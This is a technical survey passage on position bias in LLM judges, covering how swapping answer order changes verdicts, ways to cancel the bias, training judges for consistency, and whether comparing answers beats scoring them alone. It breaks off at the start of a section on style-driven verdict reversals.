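Let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and $q$ the probability when A comes second. If the judge samples each verdict independently, the verdicts in the two orders conflict with probability

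$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Two verdicts in the same order conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the order, which averages $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting this average from the first expression leaves

$$(p-q)^2.$$

For the close pair above, swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict 59% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than repeating the comparison in the same order (39%). For the clear pair, the figures are 29% and 24%, a difference of 5 points. A sampling judge with no position bias would still contradict itself on 48% of order swaps for the close pair, so the raw inconsistency rate can make a noisy judge look much more biased than it is.

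The excess can instead make a sizeable effect look small, because it squares the difference. If the order moved the probability of A by the same amount on every pair, an excess of 6 points would correspond to a shift of about 24 percentage points. A judge that always returns its most likely verdict would reverse that verdict on every swap of the close pair and on no swap of the clear pair, and would never change it on a repetition.

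Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use this excess to measure bias. They show that it can't overstate the effect of order as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the swap. It can understate the effect, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the swap caused. They estimate a shortfall of about 18% for their least consistent judges, and it would be larger if chance and order mostly affect the same close pairs.

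### From GPT-3.5 to the judges of 2026

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues also reported it in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2024). These early studies established that the bias existed, but they tested too few judges, on only one kind of task, to show what it depends on.

Shi and colleagues ran a broader study, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. It included comparisons of more than two answers and produced over 150,000 evaluations. They conclude that chance doesn't explain position bias and that its size varies considerably across judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers, as the log-odds model predicts, and only weakly on the length of the parts of the prompt.

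Lukassen and colleagues compared two older judges with five from 2026. The judges saw 439 questions on subjects from code to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from public preference datasets. They had to write a short explanation and then name a winner, and could not call a tie. Each judge saw every pair twice in one order and once in the reverse order.

The researchers put the preferred answer first in half of the pairs. The benchmark they started from always shows it first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100% accuracy.

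| Judge | Verdict changed after a swap | Changed on repetition | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |

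The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both favoured the first answer. When an answer moved from first to second position, its share of wins fell by 36 to 42 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 22 to 23 points with GPT-4o.

None of the five newer judges meets the researchers' criterion for position bias, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 5 points. A judge that doesn't meet it may still be biased. The intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku 5.5 extend up to 10 and 9 points, and the order had a statistically significant effect on every newer judge except Gemini 3.8 Flash.

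The remaining effect also differs in direction. With Qwen, moving an answer to second place lowered its share of wins by 6 to 8 points, which suggests a mild preference for the first answer. With Haiku 5.5, the same move lowered the share by 2 points for the better answers and raised it by 1 point for the worse ones. To the extent that Haiku's order effects are real, they mostly cancelled out over the whole set.

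### Judges that write no explanation

The same experiment included eight typed decision models, which are classifiers that return probabilities instead of text. All eight counted as position-biased under the experiment's rule, with an excess of 8 points for Jev and Perplexity Decider, 12 for D1, 14 for Clef, 15 for Solar Decide, 19 for Kev and Clef Flash, and 24 for Tev1.

Most of these models almost never change a verdict when given the same prompt again, so their excess is close to their raw rate of change after a swap. The exception is Solar Decide, which changed 24% of its verdicts after a swap and about 10% when the prompt stayed the same.

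Changing the layout of the request didn't remove the problem. Seven or more of the eight models still met the rule when Lukassen and colleagues put the question and each answer in separate fields, and when they asked one question per criterion and averaged the probabilities. Every version included an instruction not to let the order influence the decision.

A tie-breaking rule in a judge's code can also create position bias. When the two probabilities were exactly equal, Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide always returned option A, the answer shown first. Tev1 produced 414 of these ties in 15,195 requests. Lukassen and colleagues excluded them, but a developer who accepts the returned option would record each tie as a win for the first answer.

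### Which pairs change?

Typed decision models report how sure they are of each verdict, which allows a direct test of whether close pairs are more vulnerable to a change in order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), cited by Lukassen and colleagues, reports such a test of Jev. Reversing the order changed 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, and three of the 1,293 verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9.

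Their own data have a similar pattern when they pool position with most of the other irrelevant cues they tested, such as a claim about what the majority prefers. These cues changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. Among the preference data, verdicts changed most often on pairs that matched an answer by GPT-4 against one by GPT-4 Turbo, and least often on pairs that matched tested code against code by open models. Two versions of GPT-4 are likely to write answers of similar quality, so this fits the pattern too, though the datasets also differ in subject.

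The meta-judge from the self-rewarding experiments likewise showed its strongest position bias when the two scores were equal.

However, which pairs are close depends partly on the judge. When swapping the answers changed one typed decision model's verdict, it also changed another's on 32% of those pairs, compared with 14% of the remaining pairs. For two LLM judges from 2026, the figures were 14% and 9%. The overlap should have been larger if all judges had found the same pairs close and had been biased on them. For the newer LLM judges, the overlap is small partly because many of their verdict changes come from chance.

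The order of the answers can change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. On about a fifth of the pairs, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 10 percentage points. The clear pair in the log-odds example also keeps its winner when the probability drops from 95% to 73%. Such a shift doesn't appear in the written verdict, but a developer who uses the probability as a reward would pass the shift on to the model in training.

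### A judge that picked the second summary four times in five

The low figures for the newer LLM judges seem to conflict with a result from Zhang and colleagues. They had three judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders at temperature 0. The judges answered with a single letter and could choose C for a tie.

The published percentages count only the pairs on which the order made a difference, which were 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 329 for GPT-4o-mini. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders in 87% of those pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 83%, so the percentages make the two look equally biased even though the order affected Haiku far more often. The next table uses all 1,000 sampled pairs instead, assuming every judge saw all of them.

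| Judge | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Tie in one order only | Same verdict in both orders | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 79.4% | 11.3% | 9.2% | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 27.3% | 2.9% | 67.1% | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 85.8% | −0.11 |

With $b = -2.35$, the order determines the likely winner unless the judge would, without the bias, prefer one of the summaries at least 99% of the time. This threshold is about 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek.

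These values of $b$ are rough. The method estimates them from the letters the judges returned and human ratings of the same summaries, without the judges' probabilities. In simulation, it estimated a true bias of 2.0 as 1.40 and a true bias of zero as 0.01. If it also underestimates strong biases in real judges, the value for Haiku 4.5 is too small. The counts of repeated letters are striking and don't depend on this estimate.

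### Can both results be right?

The findings conflict less when the rates share a denominator. Swapping the answers changed 14.2% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts, counting changes to or from a tie, which is close to the 15% for Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku 5.5. Yet Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek effectively position-invariant, while the other two are borderline by Lukassen and colleagues' standard for bias. Nobody repeated the DeepSeek requests in the same order, so we don't know how much of its 14.2% is due to chance. Temperature 0 should keep that share small, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

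The remaining comparison is between Haiku 4.5, at 90.8%, and Haiku 5.5, at 15%. Part of this gap may be because newer models are better, and the fall from GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4o to the models of 2026 supports this. But age can't explain all of it, because Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini and was far more sensitive to order on the same summaries.

The summaries may have been harder to tell apart than the answers in the other experiment. Eight people rated each pair, and their disagreement, measured by the entropy of their votes, averaged 63% of the maximum. Still, all three judges compared the same summaries, and one changed 14% of its verdicts while another changed 91%, so the changes depend on each judge's bias as well as on how close the summaries are.

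The result for Haiku 4.5 is more surprising because it could have answered C, for a tie, and almost never did so in both orders. A judge that has to name a winner may use position to choose between equal answers. Haiku 5.5 had no tie option, yet its verdicts changed much less often when the answers were swapped.

The prompts also differed in two ways that may matter more. Lukassen and colleagues asked for an explanation before the verdict and told the judge to disregard the order. Zhang and colleagues asked for an impartial verdict without mentioning the order, and allowed only a one-letter answer. Writing an explanation first lets the judge compare specific points, such as whether each summary mentions the main event, before it chooses a letter.

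The evidence supports only the conclusion that recent LLM judges that explain their verdicts show small order effects on general questions. It would be unsafe to assume the same of a small judge that returns only a letter, even one from the same family. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to test both versions of Haiku on the same pairs with both prompts.

### What causes the preference for a position?

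A language model processes the first answer somewhat differently from the second. In a typical model, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also receives information about each token's position, so it can treat identical text differently in the two places.

This asymmetry allows order to affect the verdict, but we can't use it to predict which answer will benefit. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured the first answer, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini favoured the second. Among the typed decision models, five gave an answer a higher average probability when it came second, and three gave it a lower one.

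Lukassen and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with two typed decision models built from it, Clef and Perplexity Decider. Moving an answer from first to second place lowered its share of wins by 6 to 8 points with Qwen, raised it by 7 to 9 points with Clef, and left it unchanged on average with Perplexity Decider. The shared starting model evidently doesn't determine the direction of the effect. The difference may come from later training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way of reading off the verdict. The experiment changed all of these together, and they don't claim to know which is responsible.

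Turning Qwen into Clef may not have made the judge more sensitive to order. Swapping the answers changed 14.8% of Qwen's verdicts and 13.9% of Clef's, a difference well within chance. The excess over random changes rose from 6 to 14 points because Clef almost always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, whereas Qwen changes 9% of its verdicts. If Qwen's random changes fall mostly on close pairs, subtracting them also removes some of its real order effect.

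Swapping the answers changed 8% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, while repeating the comparison changed practically none, so order does affect its verdicts. But the changes favoured the two positions equally. A single $b$ can't describe this, because it would push every pair towards the same position. The bias must vary from pair to pair, perhaps with the subject or with some difference between the answers. Zhang and colleagues outline an extension in which the bias depends on features such as the difference in length, but they haven't tested it.

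All of these experiments compare a judge's inputs with its outputs. They can rule out a simple explanation, such as a fixed preference for the answer the judge reads last, but they can't show whether the cause lies in attention, the position information or the training data.

### From a biased verdict to a label

Suppose a developer uses a judge with $b = 0.5$ to label many close pairs, each with $\theta = 0.2$ in favour of the better answer, and asks about each pair only once. Without bias, 60% of the labels would favour the better answer. That share rises to 80% if the better answer always comes first and falls to 35% if it always comes second, in which case DPO would then train the model to prefer the worse answer.

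A pipeline can fix the order like this by accident, for example by always listing the current model's answer before an older model's. The labels then favour whatever distinguishes the current model's writing, good or bad, and collecting more labels strengthens the error.

When the order is chosen at random for each pair, 58% of the labels favour the better answer, so a moderate bias does little harm beyond adding some noise. A strong bias still does serious damage. With $b = -2.35$, the estimate for Haiku 4.5, and a clear pair with $\theta = 1$, random order gives 53% correct labels, little better than chance, while an unbiased judge would get 88% right.

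Lukassen and colleagues note that verdicts on close pairs that reverse when the answers are swapped may do little harm to a ranking of whole systems, because close pairs contribute little to the ranking. That reasoning doesn't apply to preference labels, because DPO initially weights all labels equally.

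## Does judging both orders remove position bias?

Showing a judge each pair in both orders cancels its preference for a position, as long as that preference is equally strong whichever answer it favors. It doesn't cancel a preference for features of the answers themselves, such as length. A developer still has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict.

### One pair, four procedures

For the close pair from the log-odds model ($\theta = 0.2$, $b = 0.5$), the judge picks the better answer, A, 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when A comes second. The table shows the results of four procedures on this pair if the judge samples each verdict.

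| Procedure | A chosen | B chosen | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, random order | 58% | 42% | none |
| Both orders, drop disagreements | 28% | 13% | 59%, dropped |
| Both orders, call disagreements ties | 28% | 13% | 59%, tied |
| Both orders, average the judge's probabilities | 100% | 0% | none |

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias from favoring either model when two models are compared over many pairs. If the models are equally good, each wins half the time, however biased the judge is. If one is better, its win rate is above 50%, but not by as much as it should be. On clear pairs with $\theta = 1$, it's 84% instead of 88%.

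The individual labels still contain the bias, and if a dataset doesn't record the order, its users can't tell which labels are less reliable.

Calling disagreements ties doesn't change the average win rate if a tie counts as half a win for each side, the rule that *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) uses in its tournaments between answers. With $p$ and $q$ for A's chances when it comes first and second, A's expected score is

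$$pq + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] = \frac{p+q}{2},$$

which is also its chance of winning under random order. The second request makes the result less noisy, but costs as much as comparing a new pair.

Like a saturated judge's ties, these ties can mislead when used as training labels, because the judge does prefer A. A stronger position bias would produce more ties from the same preference.

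### What survives when disagreements go

Two verdicts that agree are more reliable than one. Among the pairs that survive, the odds of A over B are

$$\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)} = e^{\ell_1 + \ell_2} = e^{4\theta}.$$

The position bias $b$ cancels out, so whatever its size, 69% of the surviving labels favour A for the close pair and 98% for the clear pair.

The bias does affect how many pairs get a label. With $b = 0.5$, 41% of close pairs and 71% of clear pairs get one. With $b = -2.35$, the rough estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, only 2% and 6% do.

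Dropping pairs whose verdict changes with the order favors pairs with a clear winner, as dropping tied scores does. This effect is stronger with a judge that always returns its most likely verdict, because a pair close enough for the order to decide the verdict then never produces a label.

Judging both orders wastes more requests when a model's answers have become similar, as they can in later rounds of self-training. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pairs are clear and the rest are close. A judge that returns its most likely verdict produces labels only for the 500 clear pairs. If a later round has only 100 clear pairs, 2,000 requests produce 100 labels, none of them about the small differences that now separate most of the answers.

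### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Averaging the judge's probabilities keeps the close pair and gives A 58%. Averaging the log-odds, 1.4 and −0.6, gives 0.4, or 60%, which would be the judge's probability for A without position bias. Both averages put A ahead whenever $\theta$ is positive, so a developer who needs only a winner can use either.

Whether to average probabilities or log-odds matters when the size of the preference becomes a reward or a soft label. For the clear pair with $b = -2.35$, averaging the probabilities gives 53%, while averaging the log-odds recovers the full 88%.

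Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL* that averaged probabilities also fit badly into a ranking. Suppose the best of three answers is one unit of log-odds above the second, which is one unit above the worst, and position adds or subtracts two units. Averaging the probabilities and converting back gives a gap of 0.45 between neighbouring answers and 1.05 between the best and the worst. No three scores can produce those gaps, because the two smaller gaps add up to 0.90, not 1.05. Averaging the log-odds instead gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which three scores can produce.

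Neither average helps much if writing out reasons has led the judge to put nearly all its probability on one verdict. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.98 in one order and 0.03 in the other, the average is close to 0.5, which is effectively a tie. In their tests of the judgment distribution, Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the written reasons always reduced the mean squared gap between the two orders, even where it increased the mean absolute gap. This means the judges had fewer extreme reversals but sometimes more small ones.

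### A position moves, but length stays with the answer

A swap reveals position bias because the same answer appears in both places. A judge's taste for long or elaborate answers is different. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer, $i$, to the second, $j$, as

$$s_i - s_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + \kappa.$$

Here $s$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the weight the judge gives to elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bias toward the first position (equal to $2b$ in the earlier model).

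Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount $\delta$ and lower $c$ by the same amount. Every probability stays exactly as it was, because

$$(s_i + \delta x_i) - (s_j + \delta x_j) + (c - \delta)(x_i - x_j) = s_i - s_j + c\,(x_i - x_j).$$

We can't tell from the verdicts whether elaborate answers are better or the judge merely likes them. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that using 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. A method meant to remove length bias using the verdicts alone relies on an assumption about how length relates to quality.

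One experiment used pools of 30 answers built from true and false statements, with five fully correct answers in each pool and empty elaboration added independently of quality. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as simple win counts. Removing the part of the scores that correlated with length raised this to 85%. This shows that the remaining errors had a cause that swapping the order can't correct. It doesn't show that swapping is useless, because the simple counts seem to have already included both orders of every pair.

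The length correction made results worse where length was a real sign of quality. On news summaries with human scores, it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. To measure the preference for elaboration directly, Xu and colleagues had to compare terse and elaborate versions of the same content, so that differences in quality cancelled out.

You can measure a constant position effect without judging any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees carpet answer Q before R, R before S, and Q before S. Adding the log-odds of the first two comparisons and subtracting those of the third leaves the position effect $\kappa$, because the qualities cancel. Cai and colleagues give a general test of whether a set of comparisons allows this. A set fails the test if the current model's answers always come before an older model's, because the position effect is then indistinguishable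 from extra quality in every current answer. If each prompt has only one pair and the answers are new each time, measuring the effect requires swapping the order.

### If the bias differs from pair to pair

Averaging the two log-odds cancels each pair's own $b$, so the bias can differ between pairs. A correction that uses one estimate for the whole judge requires the bias to be the same for every pair. If $b$ is 1 on programming questions and 0 on casual ones, an estimate of 0.5 removes only half of the bias on the programming questions and adds bias to the casual ones.

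Even within a pair, the size of the position bias may differ between the two orders. Suppose the first position is worth 0.2 to a short answer A but 0.8 to a long answer B. With $\theta = 0.2$, A's log-odds are 0.8 when it comes first and −1.2 when it comes second, which average to −0.2. The corrected verdict gives A a 45% probability of being better and so picks the wrong answer. The problem can't be detected from the two measurements, because some $\theta$ and $b$ will always fit them exactly.

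An estimate of position bias may not carry over from one task to another, either. Xu and colleagues tested three judges that also appeared in the earlier test on news summaries. On the scale of $b$, GPT-4o-mini's bias was −0.42 on the constructed answers and −0.57 on the summaries, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's was close to zero on both. Claude Haiku 4.5's was close to zero on the constructed answers but −2.35 on the summaries. Haiku's estimate on the constructed answers comes from only three pools, and opposite order effects on different pairs could cancel out in it. Even so, nobody should correct one dataset with a bias measured on the other.

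### Small gains in essay scoring

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) measured how judging both orders affects scores learned from pairwise comparisons. The judges compared 5,000 pairs of essays in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A small network then learned a score for each essay from these verdicts. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed with the order, and the agreement with human grades (quadratic weighted kappa) without and with the correction. The essays come from ASAP (school essays) and TOEFL11 (essays by learners of English).

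| Judge | ASAP, changed | ASAP, kappa | TOEFL11, changed | TOEFL11, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

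Only the two least consistent judges gained 0.02 or more from judging both orders, and only on TOEFL11. Shibata and Miyamura drew the pairs in random order, so position bias had probably mostly cancelled out in the uncorrected scores too. Judging both orders also doubled the number of requests. Comparing 10,000 pairs once might have helped as much, since accuracy rose with the number of comparisons, but they didn't test the two methods with the same number of requests.

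### Interleaving the answers

*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, PORTIA, which changes the prompt so that neither answer comes first as a whole. PORTIA cuts each answer at sentence boundaries into three parts of similar length and places the matching parts next to each other. It then runs the judge in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, it recuts the answers so that the matching parts share as many words as possible, and runs the judge again.

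On questions from MT-Bench, consistency rose by a relative 47% on average across six judges and three forms of comparison. Much of that average gain came from judges that started with low consistency. When the judges only named the better answer, consistency rose from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2, from 78.1% to 88.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4.

Some of the gain comes from trying again. A judge that guessed at random each time would agree with itself on half of its attempts, and a second attempt would raise that to 75% without improving its judgment. Agreement with people is better evidence. It rose from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5 (seven more questions out of 80) and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4 (four more). But an inconsistent verdict probably counted as a disagreement, so having more consistent verdicts would also have raised these figures.

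### Adding human comparisons

Removing position bias leaves the judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. DIAL estimates a position effect for each judge, finds the ranking the judges share after correction, and uses a limited number of human comparisons to decide how far to trust that ranking.

A shared ranking reduces the number of human labels needed because it leaves less to estimate. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 differences. If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, the only unknown is how strongly they follow it, and the expected statistical error is about 19 times smaller. But if the shared ranking is wrong, the resulting error doesn't shrink as human comparisons accumulate. DIAL therefore gives the judges less weight when doing so improves its predictions of held-out human verdicts.

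Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts, collected in both orders. They then simulated an unbalanced dataset in which only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order. Rankings that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human verdicts, while DIAL's rankings stayed stable, even after they added eight simulated judges that responded only to position.

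On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on 20 models, DIAL ranked the models well with few human comparisons. Human comparisons alone gave a usable estimate in every trial only when there were at least 800 of them. From that point, DIAL's advantage over human comparisons alone was modest. A simpler calibration method beat human comparisons alone by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau (1 means identical rankings), and DIAL came within 0.013 of that method.

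These experiments rank a fixed set of models that are compared repeatedly. Preference data usually contain new answers for every prompt, so there's no lasting ranking to calibrate. A developer could still reuse the estimated position effects, though they may not transfer from one task to another.

### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Telling a judge to avoid position bias is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. The judges that Zheng and colleagues found to be biased were given this instruction, as were the typed decision models, but neither result shows what would have happened without it.

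Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* tested the effect of telling judges to avoid position bias. Across eight models, judges choosing between options called "Response A" and "Response B" picked B about 61% of the time. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction raised the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. Its effects differed with other labels, and in one setup that was more balanced without the instruction, judges given it picked option A 26.6% of the time. The essay gives no margins of error, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that the instruction helps.

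Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the tilt by four to seven points, so part of what looks like position bias may be a preference for a letter. Swapping the answers cancels both preferences if the letter A always goes to whichever answer comes first. If each answer keeps its letter when it moves, the swap doesn't cancel the preference for the letter.

### Training a judge to be consistent

Since 2025, several groups have trained judges to give the same verdict in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 22,000 pairs for which they knew the better answer. Training on both orders instead of one random order barely changed consistency on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of right and wrong answers. Swapping the order changed 36.8% of verdicts after training on both orders and 36.7% after training on one. Rewarding the judge only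 when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, change how GRPO compares the judge's attempts. They sample 16 verdicts in each order and give each verdict the advantage

$$\frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{all}}}{s_{\text{all}}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{order}}}{s_{\text{order}}},$$

where $R$ is its reward, and the means and standard deviations cover all 32 verdicts or only the 16 in the same order. Consider a judge that always picks the first answer. It is right 16 times in one order and wrong 16 times in the other, so within each order all the rewards are equal and ordinary GRPO learns nothing. The term that covers both orders still gives +1 to the right verdicts and −1 to the wrong ones. That term alone wasn't enough in practice, though, and left the judge about where it had started.

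The table splits the results by what happened in both orders. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs, mostly from reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Judge | Right in both | Wrong in both | Verdict changed | Right, if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 on PPE, both orders in training | 39.1% | 24.1% | 36.8% | 62% |
| J1 on PPE, consistency reward | 43.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 62% |
| J4R on JudgeBench, before training | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 71% |
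| J4R on JudgeBench, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 67% |
| J4R on JudgeBench, orders linked | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 70% |

Both methods made the judges more consistent, but the consistent verdicts were no more accurate than before. Of the pairs that had received different verdicts in the two orders, the judges now got some right in both orders and others wrong in both. With J1, a developer who drops pairs with conflicting verdicts would get 71 labels per hundred pairs instead of 63, with about the same share of errors. The accuracy of a single verdict, averaged over the two orders, also changed little, falling by half a point with J1's consistency reward and rising by less than two points with J4R.

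*FairJudge* (2026) also trains with rewards for consistency, and treats answer length and formatting, like order, as irrelevant to the verdict. But a judge can't safely ignore length in every case because, as Xu and Zeng's team noted, it may be a sign of quality.

The training data also matter. J4R was trained on logic and mathematics problems, and its agreement with the preferred answer fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, which are closer to ordinary preference data.

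## Is comparing answers better than scoring them?

A judge can notice more easily that answer Q to the carpet question omits the patch test when it also sees answer R, which includes it. Comparison also avoids score saturation, because the judge can still prefer one of two answers that would both get the top score of 5.

Many researchers prefer comparison for these reasons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise verdicts as more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which open models ranked search results more than 10% better when they compared two documents at a time than when they scored each document separately.

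*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested both formats on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, then compared the two directly, with ties allowed. In the direct comparisons, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices revealed differences that the scores had not.

### Translations scored alone and in a group

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of the two formats. The judge analyses the differences between several translations of one sentence, ranks them and then scores each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged translations both this way and one at a time. The table gives the range of top-score rates over seven test sets, and the average share of pairs in the correct order over the six sets that didn't use Gemini's own labels.

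| Judge | Top scores, alone | Top scores, in a group | Correct order, alone | Correct order, in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% | 56.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% | 51.7% | 67.7% |

Gemini may not produce many ties, even though its rate of top scores in a group still looks high. In most of these test sets, five typical groups contain 17 translations, so a judge that gave exactly one top score per group would have a rate of 5/17, or 29%.

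The gain in accuracy was largest on a set of Chinese and English sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each pair of translations had one by an expert and one by a weaker model, and the researchers assumed that the expert's was better. Gemini ordered 51.3% of the pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 88.9% when it saw both together. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.8%.

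Ties account for some of this, because a tie counts as an error when the true ranking has a winner. But even if every error in absolute scoring had been a tie, and a coin toss had settled each one, Gemini would have reached 75.6% and DeepSeek-R1 73.6%, still well below their results when given both translations together. The comparison itself must therefore have improved the judges' accuracy.

A continuous score can also do well without any comparison. CometKiwi-XXL, a trained metric that scores translations one at a time, averaged 60.2% on the six sets, better than either LLM judge scoring alone. However, it reached only 46.7% on the difficult sentences.

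### Training on group scores

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 are too slow and expensive to judge every translation during training, so Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to score translations in groups. They used this judge, called GRRM, as the reward model in GRPO, with four translations per prompt. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to score translations one at a time.

The reward from the judge that scored each translation separately rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, while GRRM's rose more slowly and kept fluctuating. The published curves show the level of the reward but not its spread within groups, which GRPO depends on. GRRM also scores translations relative to others in their group, so its scores could stay below the maximum however good the translations became.

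The quality of the final translations is better evidence. The table gives their average scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which had a human translation for reference.

| Reward in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Judge scoring translations alone | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
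| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The very low scores occurred because the model had started to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language, and the judge that scored each translation on its own didn't penalise this. A judge that compares an English answer with a German one is very unlikely to miss the difference. For translations into English, where this mistake can't happen, GRRM's advantage was less than one point.

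Saturation probably isn't the main cause of the wrong-language answers, since the Bradley-Terry reward model has no maximum score and had the same problem. The two judges also differed in their training labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Gemini labelled the training data for both, but it labelled translations one at a time for the judge that scored them individually, so that judge learned from labels that were already saturated.

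### Ranking solutions that are all correct

Comparison can also rank answers that a right-or-wrong reward scores the same. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, selected questions on which all eight solutions sampled from Qwen3-1.7B-Base were correct. They then had the model compare its own solutions in pairs and ranked each solution by the share of comparisons it won.

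The researchers trained the model on these rankings with either DPO, which used the best and worst solutions, or a ranking loss, which used the order of all eight and was combined with training to imitate the best one. The table gives the share of test questions the model solved in one attempt after training. The sums are long chains of additions and subtractions, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

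| Training | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 67.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 19.4% | 68.1% |
| DPO on the model's own comparisons | 14.0% | 69.3% |
| Ranking loss on the model's own comparisons | 21.2% | 55.4% |

The full ranking helped slightly more than plain imitation on the sums, but it made the model much worse on GSM8K, where even a random ranking did less damage (64.6%). The model's rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with those of a stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, so they tended slightly towards the wrong order. DPO on Qwen3-30B's comparisons raised the result to 75.5%.

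If an absolute score is the whole reward and it saturates, so that every solution in a group gets the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that group. A comparison ranks the solutions even when the judge cannot tell them apart, so a poor judge can train the model in the wrong direction. Position bias may have added to the errors here, because the model judged each pair in only one order.

### When style reverses the verdict

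Seeing two answers together makes every difference easier to notice, including ones that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this with two Llama and two Qwen judges on answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more confident, elaborate or flattering style. The rewriting was meant to preserve the content, including any mistakes.

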